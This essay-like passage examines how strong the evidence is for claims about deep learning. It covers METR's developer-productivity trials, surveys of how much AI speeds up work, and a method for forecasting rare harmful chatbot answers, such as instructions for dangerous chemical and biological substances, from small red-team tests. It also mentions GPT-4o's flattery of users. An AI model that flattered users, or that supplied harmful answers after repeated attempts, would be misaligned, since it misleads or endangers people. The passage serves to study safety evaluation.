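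Deep learning works beyond reasonable doubt, but why it works is uncertain. People who defend or attack it often confuse claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Usual success signal | Would the signal appear if the claim were false? |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task | Results far above chance, or outputs that pass an independent check | Rarely |
| A certain component helps | A slightly better score | Often, unless both versions had several seeds and equal tuning |
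| The component helps for the stated reason | The component helps | Usually, as with batch normalization |
| The system is safe | No failures during testing | Often, if failures are rare, slow to appear or hard to recognise |

The claim in the first row also needs to be about a specific task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. A high score on the index is good evidence of ability, but not good evidence that a model can replace a colleague.

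Slow feedback makes a network hard to evaluate, as it did with mercury as a treatment for late syphilis. A bank that trains a network to score loan applicants can measure the network's agreement with human assessors on the first day, but it has to wait years to learn who repays. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its loan records can look good even if the network wrongly turns down reliable people.

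### Developers who felt faster

Programmers who use AI get quick feedback on how long a task took, but they can't see how long it would have taken without AI. This badly misled the developers in a 2025 trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

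| Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 24% less |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The margin of error on the measured effect is wide, from 2% to 39% more time. Even so, a developer who thought AI had cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes had on average taken 119. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed but were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

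Keeping a careful diary wouldn't have helped any one of them much. The average developer finished about eight tasks with AI and seven without. Suppose that the natural logarithm of a task's time has a standard deviation of 0.7, so that a typical task takes between half and twice the middle value. The typical error from luck in comparing the two groups is then

$$0.7\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{7}}\approx 0.36$$

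on the same logarithmic scale, enough to make one group look over 40% slower. A real slowdown of 19% would disappear in that.

The developers reported their own times and knew when they could use AI, but they believed in it, so any bias in their reports should have made AI look better. A more serious concern is that they may not have done the same work with and without AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, so part of the extra time may have gone into larger solutions, though Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Becker and colleagues also warn that the result applies to experts on large, mature projects and may not hold for beginners, new projects or better tools.

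The tools did get better. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial of 57 developers, which METR began in August 2025. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (margin of error from 15% less to 9% more).

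METR does not trust these figures, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem. If developers held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time needed for that fifth, a measured saving of 4% on the rest would mean a true saving of 13% overall.

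Doctors once found it just as hard to leave a pneumonia patient unbled, so unwillingness to go without a practice doesn't show that it works. But the developers may have had better grounds. One of them said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. If he was right about those tasks, AI made the work 10 times as fast, a ratio at the edge of what Glasziou and colleagues would accept without a trial. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

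People's impressions have meanwhile become more enthusiastic. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, though they thought the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

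More recent measurements don't rely on how people say they feel, but each is incomplete. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but finished software increased by less, partly because colleagues needed longer to review code written with AI agents. A developer who counts only code is therefore measuring a surrogate outcome.

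METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the refusals by giving every participant an AI model. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like Louis's study of early and late bleeding, this one had no untreated group, since nobody worked without AI. It therefore shows that the newer model is better than the older one, but not how much the older one helped.

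Outsiders find it even harder to check what happens inside AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an eleven-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the increase. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

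Together, these findings make it likely that current AI tools save many programmers time. But the 2025 trial still shows that experienced people with quick feedback can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A clean record supports a claim of safety less than it supports any other claim. The rule of three, which limits what a doctor can learn from a hundred healthy babies, also applies to chatbots. If 1,000 test requests produce no dangerous answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean three million dangerous answers over a billion requests. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a dangerous answer, drawn from the same kinds of requests that users will make.

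Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A chatbot's answers vary, so a request that fails to get a harmful answer once may succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each request would get the harmful answer, where an ordinary test records only yes or no. Even tiny probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 requests has one chance in 100,000 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

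$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

They also found that the highest probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set. If Q(n) is the level that about one request in n reaches, then

$$-\log Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-k}$$

where the constants A and k come from the ten most successful requests in the test. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10⁶ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in requests should shrink it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The best of 100,000 requests should therefore work about once in 60 tries, although nothing in the small test looked alarming.

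The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, it underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but a tenfold error is large when the harm is serious.

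The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, while a popular model handles billions. They also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. But attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. In most of the experiments, the team measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes less work than judging whole answers but misses every other way to say the same thing. The method reduces the problem that the rule of three describes, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for.

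### Whether the missing theory matters here

The argument doesn't need the premise that no theory is available to correct the error. If people would have seen the same successes even if the practice didn't work, those successes are weak evidence, whether or not anyone can explain them. The premise is also only partly true, because deep learning has some relevant theory, such as the theory behind μP.

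Dropping this premise answers much of LeCun's complaint about the years when researchers abandoned neural networks. The evidence those researchers ignored was about which tasks whole systems could do, and a record of success is most convincing for claims of that kind.

A theory would still help with conditions that no test has covered. For example, the forecasts of rare failures draw on a general mathematical theory of extreme values. That theory gives some reason to expect the pattern to continue in a larger set of similar requests, but none to expect it to hold if what people ask changes. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to include explicit limits on where it applies, and safety work would benefit most from that.

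### The argument that survives

A narrower argument remains. A long record of apparent success gives little reason to believe a claim about a network when the claim would probably have looked true even if it were false, and nobody has made a comparison that could show it was false.

This argument applies to many individual components, most explanations of why they help, users' sense of how much time AI saves them, and the belief that a model has no rare dangerous failures. It doesn't apply to networks that recognise images, proofs that Lean has checked, or components that have outperformed alternatives in several fair comparisons. It doesn't show that an untested component is useless, only that reports of success shouldn't change our view of whether it works.

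A defender of deep learning can reply that release to the public is itself an enormous test. If people have used a model a billion times without a certain kind of failure, the rule of three puts the risk below three in a billion, far lower than any trial of a drug could establish. No eighteenth-century doctor had a record like that. This is a good objection, and it would defeat the argument about rare failures if users noticed every failure and traced it to the model. If they notice only a share q of them, the formula becomes

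$$(1-pq)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{nq}$$

If there have been a billion uses and people notice only one failure in a thousand, the risk of failure could be as high as three in a million per use. Up to 3,000 failures could then have already happened without anyone reporting one.

For failures that users recognise at once, q is high and the objection succeeds. Users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o within a few days. For pink disease, q was practically zero, and parents gave babies calomel for generations before anyone connected it to the disease. Wrong medical advice that sounds sensible is probably closer to the calomel case. The count also has to restart with each new model, since its failures may differ from those of the model it replaces. No count protects against a failure that would be disastrous the first time.

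Developers could estimate q by planting harmless errors of a known kind in a model's answers, with participants' consent, and counting how many of the errors anyone reports.
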